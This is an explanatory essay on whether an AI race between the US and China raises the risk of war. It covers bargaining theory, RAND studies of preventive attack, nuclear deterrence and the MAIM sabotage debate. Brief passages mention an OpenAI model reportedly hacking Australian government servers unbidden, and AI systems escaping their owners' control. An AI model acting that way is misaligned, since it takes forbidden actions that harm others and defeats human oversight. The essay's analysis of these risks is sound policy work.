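# AI races and the risk of war between states as a humanitarian cost of faster AI

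## The argument and the terms it uses

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each treats the technology as a source of national power. One argument for developing it faster is humanitarian, since each year of delay means deaths that better AI could have prevented. Better AI could shorten the search for new medicines and raise economic growth, both of which tend to save lives. To take invented figures, if a treatment that prevents 100,000 deaths a year arrives five years early, about half a million people survive who would otherwise have died waiting for it. A general speed-up of science would repeat that gain across many diseases. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), think that "a century's worth of technological progress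 in a decade seems likely" if developers keep scaling up AI without a collective agreement to slow down.

The objection is that faster AI may also cause deaths. If governments come to believe that whoever builds the best AI will dominate everyone else, they may race for it, and a race between two nuclear-armed states could end in a war that kills more people than the earlier medicine saves. This matters even if war is unlikely. If a faster pace raised the chance of a war that would kill 100 million people by one percentage point, expected deaths would rise by a million. It is hard to find out whether the pace of AI changes the chance of war at all, in which direction, and by how much. Rendall and colleagues count war as one of three dangers of a race, along with the rival winning and people losing control of the AI itself. Each of the other two has its own evidence and would need its own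 entry in a full account.

### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, requires human-level performance on "a wide variety of tasks". Rendall and colleagues use a stricter definition, requiring AI to be at least as proficient at most cognitive tasks as the most competent humans. Chinese labs simply mean AI that is "smart enough to do human work", according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of this year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. A system could meet one of these definitions well before another, so a claim that a country is or isn't pursuing AGI depends a good deal on which definition the speaker is using.

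Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the gap might be as wide as the one between people and frogs. They leave open how quickly superintelligence would follow AGI. It might develop slowly, giving governments time to adapt. Or AI systems might take over AI research and build better AI systems, which would in turn build even better ones. Writers call this loop an intelligence explosion, and it worries strategists because it could put one state far ahead before others had time to react.

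A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. Nobody knows whether AI can provide one. Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, since a state would still need to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and he thinks states could sometimes fail to do this. But what governments believe may affect the risk of war as much as what is true. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unfounded fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

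An AI race is a competition in which states or firms speed up AI development because they fear that a rival will develop more capable AI first. Two countries that both work hard on AI are racing in this sense only if fear of each other makes them go faster. One side can also race alone if it wrongly believes that its rival is racing.

Acceleration means AI progress faster than it would otherwise have been, so a claim about its effects needs to state the alternative. The alternative to the present pace might be a pause by the United States alone, a slowdown agreed between the United States and China, or a smaller budget for data centres. The risk of war may differ between these cases, so an argument that compares the present pace with a joint slowdown may not apply to a pause by one country.

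A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a preemptive attack is a response to a strike that the attacker believes is about to come. Most proposed strikes on data centres are preventive, though commentators often call them preemptive. A data centre that is training a model is not about to attack anyone, and the purpose of bombing it would be to keep its owner from gaining power. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a scenario of this kind from Stokes's study, in which a "laggard state" tries to sabotage the leader's AGI. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, follows the same logic. A strike on a data centre would be preemptive if, for example, a government believed that the machines inside were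 about to launch a cyberattack on its power grid.

Preventive attacks are tied much more closely to the pace of AI than preemptive attacks are. Fear of a rival's future strength lasts as long as the rival keeps gaining, while fear of an imminent attack can pass with the crisis.

### AI, racing and pace

Writers on this subject often run three claims together:

- Advanced AI raises the risk of war, compared with a world that never builds it.
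- Racing raises the risk of war, compared with the same technology in the hands of states that do not fear each other's lead.
- A faster pace raises the risk of war, compared with a slower one.

Only the claim about pace bears directly on a choice of speed, and it can be false while the others are true.

AI could raise the risk of war without faster AI raising it further. Suppose AGI brings a 3 per cent chance of a great-power war whenever it arrives, because it upsets the balance of power. Building it in 2030 instead of 2040 would then bring that risk ten years sooner but would not increase it. It is also not certain that AI raises the risk on balance. Rendall and colleagues list several ways in which AGI could favour peace: growth might ease conflicts over scarce resources, AI could help to monitor arms control agreements, and leaders with good advice from AI might make fewer of the misjudgements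 that start wars.

Racing and the pace of AI progress are also distinct, though less clearly so. A cheaper method of training models would speed up progress even in a world without rivalry, and two hostile states that were both short of chips could race each other slowly. In practice, fear of a rival is one cause of faster progress, so evidence about racing is relevant to speed when the speed comes from racing. Most of the argument in Rendall and colleagues is evidence of this kind. It gives reasons to think that a contest for AGI between the United States and China would be dangerous, but much less guidance on what would follow if an American company sped up for purely commercial reasons, or if both countries sped up by the same amount.

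It is also unclear whether faster AI would raise or lower the risk of war. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers that the University of Pennsylvania centre commissioned with the research organisation RAND, raises the question of whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the rapid race towards it. If the ambiguous period is the main danger, faster progress could mean fewer years at risk.

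What a decision about speed needs, then, is the added risk of war, which is a difference between two probabilities over the same span of years:

added risk = P(war, with faster AI) − P(war, with slower AI)

A forecast that puts the chance of a war over Taiwan at 10 per cent estimates the total risk of that war. If the war would be just as likely with slower AI, then faster AI adds no risk, even if the total is high.

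There are four main routes by which a race or a faster pace might lead to war:

- A state that expects a rival's AI to leave it permanently weaker may choose to fight while it still can.
- A state may sabotage a rival's AI project, by cyberattack or by bombing, and the victim may retaliate until the exchange becomes a war.
- Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island, so a race raises the stakes of a dispute that could already lead to war.
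- Armed forces in a hurry may hand decisions to AI that they do not yet understand, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis and might extend even to the launch of nuclear weapons.

Among these routes to war, the pace of AI matters most for the hasty military use of AI and the fear of a power shift, because slower change gives armies time to test their systems and rivals time to catch up. It matters less for Taiwan's exposure, which depends largely on where the chip factories are, because a somewhat slower race would not change their location.

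### The setting in late 2026

The United States leads in AI, by a margin that depends on what one measures. In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead", though an official in his post would be unlikely to say anything else. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm Rhodium Group, offers a more useful comparison. It compares China with the G7 countries and their partners at each layer of the industry, and rates the G7 group dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing, China ahead in energy, and the two sides at parity in AI models.

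A country short of chips can still match its rival's AI models, because imitating a finished model takes far less computing power than training the next one from scratch. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank's work on China, attributes China's deficit in computing power to export controls. It describes one way around the deficit, "adversarial distillation", in which developers gain unauthorised access to American models and extract their capabilities. The shortage could matter more as AI begins to automate AI research. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, an article in the ChinaTalk newsletter, describes as reasonable the prediction that the American lead will soon widen for this reason, but adds that Chinese researchers are working on self-improving machines by a different route.

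American companies and officials commonly describe AI development as a race. After Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. OpenAI has called China "determined to overtake us by 2030", a line that appears in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic over whether China is also sprinting towards AGI.

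Analysts have not settled that debate. Stokes considered four interpretations of China's conduct and concluded that its approach to AGI is best understood as a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. In his judgement, AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and it might never do so.

Others are firmer. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use, not to achieve AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise says that American firms are spending hundreds of billions of dollars in pursuit of AGI while Chinese firms are "playing a different game". Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and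 note that China does not talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They even doubt that the US government has raced consistently, because it has allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to ship its advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) see China's aims differently. In *China's Embodied AI*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) document state support for AI in robots and drones, and argue that China backs it both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. Another CSET text names several leading Chinese scientists who think that machines that learn by acting in the physical world are the most likely to reach an early form of AGI. If the CSET researchers are right, some of what looks to Washington like a practical programme of robots and factories is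 also an attempt to build AGI.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Chan is describing policymakers' aims, while the CSET paper draws heavily on scientists' beliefs, so both could be right. A country can also pursue AGI without racing for it, since a race requires that fear of a rival is speeding up the work. The CSET evidence makes it hard to maintain that China has no interest in AGI, but it does not establish that China is hurrying towards AGI because of the United States. The sceptics rely on public statements and visible conduct, which would not reveal a secret programme. On balance, the public evidence suggests that China wants AGI among other things but is not yet rushing to build it. That could change, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American account of a race takes hold.

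### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have meanwhile begun to talk about AI. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed it in Beijing in May 2026 and, according to Stokes, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The first results were limited. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found from Trump's remarks that the leaders had covered little beyond shared safety standards. China announced a bilateral dialogue but gave no date. The US government had at that point issued no matching statement, although Bessent had told CNBC that the countries would establish a protocol for AI safety.

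Xi's state visit to Washington in September achieved more. In preparation, the two countries' teams had discussed AI during trade consultations a few days earlier (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). According to the Chinese readout, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi then told Trump that the two sides could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The visit ended with an agreement on a regular dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), and on a channel through which each government could contact the other about AI incidents.

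The American name for these talks is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but this does not mean that they are about superintelligence as defined above. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and wants US government documents to call all AI "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed on the new term. The Chinese government's text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets beside the American one, uses "AI". The two texts otherwise nearly match, and both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits".

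By 11 November Bessent described the dialogue as established and the incident channel as work in progress, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik. Such a channel could be useful when an AI system does something hostile that no government ordered. In *US v China* (2026), an opinion piece published in The Straits Times the week after the state visit, Cory Alpert saw that prospect in the news that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. A prompt call might keep the victim from mistaking such an incident for an attack by another government. It would do much less to reassure a government that fears falling permanently behind, and the leaders have not changed their positions on the pace of AI. Both had rebuffed calls from within the American technology industry to slow down, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump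 hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

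## Bargaining theory and why an expected loss of power can lead to war

A government that expects to fall permanently behind in AI could ask the leading state for concessions instead of fighting. The leader would have good reason to grant them, since a war would hurt both sides. Anyone who argues that an AI race leads to war therefore has to explain why the two governments would fail to make a deal. Since the 1990s, political scientists have studied why states in general fail to make such deals, and they have identified fairly precisely which shifts in power are dangerous.

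### Why states fight when they could settle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why wars keep happening even though they are costly. Suppose that two states dispute a territory worth 1. State A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the fighting would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. A can then expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from a war, and B can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Settling would save the 0.2 that fighting would destroy, so any division that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 is better for both than war.

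A leader can think a war well worth fighting and still prefer a settlement, so Fearon considers several familiar explanations of war incomplete. No world government stops states from fighting, and a declining power may expect to do worse later, but neither fact explains why two states pass up a bargain that both would prefer. His account covers only rational leaders who weigh the harm to their state. He leaves out leaders who enjoy a war's gains while their citizens suffer the losses, although he believes such leaders matter a great deal in practice.

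One reason bargaining fails is that governments know things about their own forces and resolve that their rivals do not. Announcing the truth doesn't solve this, because a weak state that wants a better deal will make the same announcement as a strong one. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains that a state making an offer under these conditions takes a risk. The rival is more likely to accept a generous offer, but a generous offer gives up more, so the best offer usually carries some risk of refusal and war. This problem looks hard to solve for AI, because a foreign government cannot easily inspect an unreleased model, and the model's owner might overstate its abilities to deter an attack or understate them to avoid provoking one.

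Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Both states might prefer a deal in which the declining state holds its fire now and the rising state holds back later, but nothing would force the rising state to keep its word once it is strong. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, an article on the research blog Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both governments know in advance that the promise would be worthless, so the declining state may attack while it still can.

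Powell thinks that scholars have relied too much on private information to explain war. Private information explains long wars poorly, because after a few years of fighting each side has a good idea of what the other can do. It also gives an odd account of the 1930s. Britain made concessions partly because it was unsure how much Hitler wanted, and the more it learned about his aims, the surer it became that it could not accept them. If ignorance had been the main obstacle to a deal, learning more should have made a deal easier.

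The new dialogue between Washington and Beijing can reduce private information by letting the two governments exchange views on risks, and inspections of data centres could do the same. Neither would let the leading state make binding commitments about its future behaviour. Better information could even raise the risk of war if it convinced one government that the other was about to pull far ahead.

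Powell argues that even when two states cannot divide a prize, as may seem true of AI dominance, the obstacle to peace is a commitment problem. They could award the prize by a lottery with the same odds as a war, and both would gain by avoiding the destruction. They don't do so because the loser could refuse to accept the result. Fearon had treated indivisibility as a separate possible cause of war, though he found it less convincing than his other explanations.

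### A worked example of a power shift

A small model shows when a commitment problem leads to war. Two states divide a good that is worth 1 in every period, which we can take to be a year. Each values next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's, so the whole future stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The winner of a war gets the whole stream, and fighting costs the declining state 1. If p is its chance of winning, its value for war is

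W = p/(1 − 0.9) − 1

Now suppose that it waits. The most that the rising state can hand over this year is the entire good, worth 1. Next year the rising state will offer just enough to stop the declining state from fighting, which is the declining state's war value at that point. The declining state therefore attacks if

W today > 1 + 0.9 × W next year

The declining state can also refuse to fight and accept whatever the other state leaves it, so a negative W counts as 0 next year.

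| How the chance of winning changes | Cost of war | Value of attacking now | Most it can get by waiting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.5 to 0.2 at once | 1 | 4 | 1.9 | War |
| Down by 0.05 a year | 1 | 4 | 4.15 | Peace |
| From 0.5 to 0.2 at once | 3 | 2 | 1 | War |
| From 0.5 to 0.2 at once | 4 | 1 | 1 | Peace |

If the declining state's chance of winning falls by 0.05 a year, it still reaches 0.2 after six years, the same total loss as in the sudden case. But when the decline is slow, the rising state can make concessions each year that offset its rival's coming loss of power. In a sudden decline, the loss is larger than anything the rising state can concede in one year, and the declining state has little reason to trust promises of later concessions, for the reason already given. Starting from even odds, one year's concessions stop being enough when the chance of winning falls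 by about 7 percentage points in a year.

Whether a declining state attacks depends as much on the cost of war as on the speed of its decline. If war would cost it 4 or more, or at least 40 per cent of everything in dispute, it would be no better off attacking, even in the case of the sudden fall, and so it would accept becoming weaker.

These numbers are illustrative, and they are sensitive to an assumption about who gains from peace. The example lets the rising state keep all the later savings from not fighting. Powell instead considers the most that the rising state could credibly give up, which is everything except what it could win by war. If war costs the rising state 1 as well, it could win 7 of the 10 by fighting after the sudden fall, so it can credibly leave 3 to its rival. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, slightly less than the 4 from attacking, so war still follows.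 Under this assumption, the fall in a single year must exceed about 27 points, instead of 7, to cause war, and peace holds if war costs each side more than about 1.16.

Powell's general condition for war is

0.9 × M₁(next year) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

Here B is the value of the whole stream, and M₁ and M₂ are the amounts the rising and declining states could secure by fighting. The left side is how far power shifts in one period, and the right side is the surplus the states save by staying at peace. In the sudden case, the shift of 2.3 exceeds the surplus of 2. Powell summarizes this by saying that "large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power can lead to war".

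The same condition explains some preemptive wars. If striking first brings a big military advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives that advantage to its opponent, which amounts to a sudden loss of power. In Powell's version, if states are very patient and war destroys a fifth of the value in dispute, bargaining fails once a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it attacks than when its rival does. AI could create this danger without any lasting change in national power, for instance by making surprise cyberattacks much more effective.

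States also bargain over things that are themselves sources of power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, and advanced chips might be a modern one. A concession weakens the state that makes it, which makes further demands more likely. In these models, states still avoid war as long as each concession shifts power only a little. If the models apply to AI, an agreement made of small reciprocal steps would be safer than one that required a state to give up most of its computing power at once.

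Even if the balance of power never shifted, a state that has to spend heavily every year to stay level with its rival might come to see one war as cheaper than an endless race. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Dwight Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union forever "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship.

### What the model implies about pace

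In the worked example, the chance of winning depends on relative power. If faster AI increased the power of the United States and China equally, that chance would not change, and the model would give no reason to expect a preventive war. Speed matters when it widens the gap between them or leaves them less time to adjust, so an American lead that might be harmless if it built up over ten years could be dangerous if it appeared in one.

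A shift in power also has to pass a certain speed before it leads to war. In the first version of the example, raising the yearly loss of power from 2 points to 4 changes nothing, but raising it from 5 to 10 causes a war that would not otherwise happen. Nobody knows where the real threshold lies, so a forecaster would have to treat the chance of war as rising gradually with the speed of the shift. How fast power would shift under a given AI policy is a separate question, and Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree partly about that. Kreps thinks faster progress could steady relations between states, while Brundage thinks it would unsettle them.

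Even a government that knew all the numbers could not use them to predict a particular war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a critique of Fearon's paper, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but do not guarantee it, and that explaining why one crisis ends in war and another does not is much like explaining why a coin came up heads. On this view, bargaining theory identifies the conditions under which war becomes more likely, so it is still useful for estimating an added risk of war.

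### Would AGI be a shift of this kind?

The most direct study of preventive war over AI comes from RAND. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the development of AGI could tempt states to attack, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival. They took for granted, for the sake of the analysis, that rapid technical progress continues, and looked at its political consequences. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables in their framework:

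- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power;
- how well different preventive strategies would work;
- what those strategies would cost;
- how far leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable.

The size and speed of the shift and the cost of war also appear in the worked example. The other two variables relax assumptions that the example barely defends. The first assumption is that a war settles the matter permanently. An attack on AI development might not, since a state that loses a data centre may still have its researchers, its designs and other data centres. An attack that only delays the loss of power by a year or two is worth much less. The second assumption is that the rising state will extract as much as it can from its rival. Canada does not plan preventive wars against the United States, and a government that expected to be on similarly decent terms with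 a stronger neighbour would have less to fear from decline.

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios for preventive action and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also judged that an attack is more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings but makes the comparison about preventive attacks rather than preventive war. That wording seems better because a state could sabotage a rival's project without causing a war.

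The finding about monopolies contradicts the usual picture, in which a lagging state attacks the leader. The bargaining model suggests some reasons. A laggard would have to attack a strong opponent based on a forecast about AGI that doesn't exist yet. A state that already had AGI would know how valuable it was, and might have used it to build weapons that reduced its losses in an attack. The monopolist would then be in the position of the declining state, since its rival's AGI would end its advantage. If this is right, winning the race would not remove the danger of war, and the United States should worry about its own temptation to attack at least as much as about China's.

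According to the passages that Import AI quotes, the odds of attack are highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. The risk is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces. The newsletter suggests that warning governments about how powerful AI might become may therefore help officials prepare for it, but may also make them more willing to attack.

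In an article that RAND summarised in November 2025, RAND researchers Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak set out six ways in which AI might contribute to war and concluded that it probably won't. Besides preventive war, they consider whether a state with new military or economic advantages might see an opportunity for aggression. In Fearon's terms, this second case needs further explanation, because a state that has become much stronger should be able to get what it wants by threatening force. One possible explanation is private information, as the victim might not believe that its opponent's AI was as good as claimed.

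It is hard to say how much to rely on the RAND conclusion. It is a careful judgement, but there have been no AGI crises to check it against. A "low" probability could also still matter here, given how many people such a war could kill. And the judgement concerns the total risk, so it leaves open how much of that risk a slower pace would remove.

### The case for racing as a reason to attack

People who want the United States to race for superintelligence often say that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage. They usually also assume that other governments believe this, since otherwise there would be little need to hurry. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept both beliefs for the sake of argument and ask how a rival that shared them would behave. The rival would expect that if it lost the race, its nuclear deterrent would stop working and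 it would remain independent only through the winner's goodwill, so it would have good reason to attack the project before it was complete.

Attacking the United States could bring nuclear retaliation, which would be no better for a rival than losing the race. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rival might judge that it could keep the fighting limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, knowing that Washington also wanted to avoid a nuclear war. They add that having non-nuclear options may make an attack more likely, because such an attack seems less likely to provoke full-scale retaliation. They call these attacks preemptive, though their purpose would be preventive.

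The argument depends heavily on this step. In the worked example, it means the attacker thinks the war will cost it 1 or 3, not 4 or more. That belief is sound only if the attack is small enough to avoid escalation but large enough to remove the American lead. A hack that damages one training run might avoid escalation, and destroying many sites across the country might remove the lead, but it is not clear that any attack would do both. A government could still believe that it had found one that would.

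Katzke and Futerman set out three exceptions to their argument. A rival would not attack if it did not grasp the importance of superintelligence, did not know about the project, or thought it could win the race. The first exception contradicts the beliefs that motivated the race. The second is unlikely because a project of this size needs enormous data centres, which would probably make it impossible to keep secret. In the third, the race is close enough for the rival to hope to win, so the United States cannot be sure of winning.

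The exceptions seem to fit the current situation fairly well. China does not yet appear to be racing, and its AI models are roughly level with those of the G7. A Chinese government that doubted the importance of superintelligence, or expected to keep up, would have little reason to attack. The danger would grow if Beijing came to share the American racers' beliefs about superintelligence and then saw itself falling behind. Rendall and colleagues, drawing on Katzke and Futerman, think a race would also worsen existing tensions.

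*The Manhattan Trap* takes the racers' beliefs as premises and shows that anyone who holds them cannot treat racing as the safe option. It doesn't show that the beliefs are true or that many leaders hold them. The argument also applies to people who speed up AI for other reasons. An American company might do so to cure diseases, but a rival government that expected the result to be military dominance would have the same reason to attack as if the company had been working for the Pentagon.

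Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face what they call a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to a race and races only if it believes the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does best by racing whatever the other does. States in a trust dilemma need a way to check that nobody is cheating. This would also ease the commitment problem, because other states would see a state break its promise to hold back before it had become strong.

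Researchers disagree about whether states could verify an agreement to limit AI. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. In the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are so closely mixed, and often so alike, that monitoring would have to intrude on a state's military and economic secrets. These claims are about different things, since a giant training project may be visible from its chips and power supply even if inspectors cannot tell what the finished model is for. An agreement to limit the largest projects therefore looks more feasible than one to limit military AI, though it would be harder to enforce if a new training method needed far fewer chips.

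### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

Both the argument for racing and the reason for attacking become much weaker if superintelligence cannot defeat a nuclear power. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter of the Perry World House collection, Fearon argues that AGI would not take away a well-prepared nuclear state's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack.

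A disarming strike is extremely complex, and the attacker could never test it under real conditions. Even a few surviving weapons might destroy several of the attacker's cities. The defender has many cheap ways to spoil the plan, such as building decoys, moving its forces at random, cutting its command systems off from outside networks and developing other means of delivering warheads. Fearon thinks that a perfect defence against incoming nuclear weapons faces similar obstacles. He concludes that even a state with an enormous AGI-driven lead in wealth and conventional forces could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more about AGI helping individuals and small groups to make biological, chemical and radiological weapons, which would be a harm from AI but not a war between great powers.

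*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, takes a similar view of early superintelligence. The leading state would have to neutralise its rival's weapons before the rival noticed and intervened. If AI progress took months or years to reach that point, China would probably have time to respond. An unexpected jump, perhaps from a breakthrough in algorithms, could leave it too little time, but IAPS thinks this would be surprising given the fairly steady progress so far.

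In the bargaining model, a secure deterrent discourages war in two ways. It limits how much a state can lose by falling behind, because its rival still cannot conquer it, and it makes war far more destructive. In Powell's version with very patient states, no shift in power makes a preventive war worth fighting if the war would destroy at least half of the value in dispute. An all-out nuclear war would surely destroy more than half.

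Nuclear weapons protect a state's survival better than its other interests. A China that kept its deterrent could still lose influence in Asia, its position in Taiwan and much of its export trade to a country with far better AI. Those losses might tempt it into sabotage, though probably not into starting a general war. The limited attacks that Katzke and Futerman describe also remain possible, since a state may doubt that its opponent would start a nuclear war over an attack on a data centre. If Fearon is right about second-strike capability, the remaining risk is mostly that smaller attacks escalate.

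The main reply to Fearon is that governments act on what they believe. In the same Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that fear of a disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Brundage likewise warns that a state might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it thought its rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. Fearon's argument answers this only to the extent that the officials who control nuclear weapons accept it, and their own AI experts may be telling them something different.

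The reply is correct, but the fear has to be strong enough to justify the certain losses of war. The worked example shows roughly how strong. Suppose the declining state thinks that its chance of winning will either drop from 0.5 to 0.2 next year or stay the same. Waiting is worth 1.9 if the drop comes and 4.6 if it doesn't, while attacking now is worth 4. The state attacks only if it puts the probability of the drop above about 22 per cent. If its losses from war were 3 instead of 1, that threshold would rise to about 44 per cent, and if they were 4, it would not attack even if it were certain of the drop. A cautious government would not attack a nuclear power over a vague worry about American AI, but it might if its intelligence service confidently reported a coming loss of power, particularly if its generals also promised that they could keep the war small.

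Mistaken fear is also hard to correct, and private information and the commitment problem reinforce each other in making it so. The United States could tell China that it was unable to destroy China's nuclear forces. But it would have every reason to say the same if it were a month away from being able to, and even a sincere assurance would not bind the next president. China could gain more confidence by making its nuclear forces harder to find and destroy, which would work whether or not the United States was telling the truth.

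## Deterrence theory and the threat of mutual sabotage

Besides attacking now or accepting decline, a state that fears a rival's AI can threaten to sabotage the rival's most dangerous projects, hoping that the threat alone will keep the rival from starting them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) around this idea and called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. If such threats worked, they would make war less likely, because no state would get far enough ahead to be worth fighting. If they failed, governments might end up carrying them out against a nuclear power.

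### The proposal

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state that built superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage over its rivals, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other powers would therefore disable the project before finding out which would happen. If each side knows this about the other, neither has much reason to begin.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe this is already the default between the great powers, because frontier AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide and easy to disrupt. They also think governments should try to preserve it. These claims need separate arguments, as Oscar Delaney points out in a December 2025 review of the debate for IAPS. States might be about to sabotage each other's AI whether or not that would be good.

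Under this theory, the actions a state might take against a rival range from espionage, through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, to physical attacks on data centres, and then to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state would start with mild measures, so that its rival had several chances to stop before any physical attack. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves, but ordinary research with help from AI would not count.

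Several measures are meant to keep sabotage under control. Governments would tell each other which projects they could not tolerate and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack killed fewer people, and would accept inspections to show which sites were only running consumer services. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects too heavily, because a government that knows it can stop a rival's project by modest means has less reason to use drastic ones.

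### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Under mutual assured destruction, a state may own nuclear weapons and even improve them. It faces retaliation only if it uses them, in which case the victim detects the attack, identifies the attacker and strikes back with its surviving weapons. The would-be attacker can foresee this, so it doesn't attack.

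Under MAIM, a state must notice that a rival's project is close to the capability it fears, judge that the project has crossed a line both sides understood, and disable it before the rival has that capability. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence effective and doubt that AI sabotage reliably meets any of them.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
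|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A nuclear attack | No obvious point in gradual progress |
| Visible warning | States can see missiles coming | Progress may be secret or hard to interpret |
| Known attacker | Usually clear | Often hard to establish |
| Ability to respond survives | Very likely | Unknown |
| Response works | Very likely | Uncertain, since the victim can rebuild |
| Owner keeps control | Weapons do not launch themselves | AI systems may escape control |
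| Shared understanding | Strong | Weak, at least in 2025 |

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, the main defence of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) object that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds MAIM to the standards of a threat to retaliate. They argue that a saboteur does not need weapons that can survive a first strike, and that a developer who expects sabotage may hold back without knowing who would carry it out. They also argue that MAIM would need to last only some years, until states could agree on something easier to verify, whereas nuclear deterrence has had to last for generations.

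Attribution matters to a victim of sabotage that wants to deter further attacks by threatening to punish them. Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House collection, points out that such threats are hard to make credible against attacks that an enemy can deny. A victim that cannot tell who sabotaged its project might do nothing, which would help mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to work, or it might blame the wrong country.

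Michael Mazarr of RAND makes a more basic objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, where he argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace between the superpowers depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, while MAIM makes striking first the normal response to danger. MAIM also puts a time limit on the decision to strike. A president unsure whether a nuclear attack is under way can wait, because a secure deterrent will still be there in an hour. But a government unsure about a rival's AI may have reason to act quickly, because a finished superintelligence might be able to block any attack.

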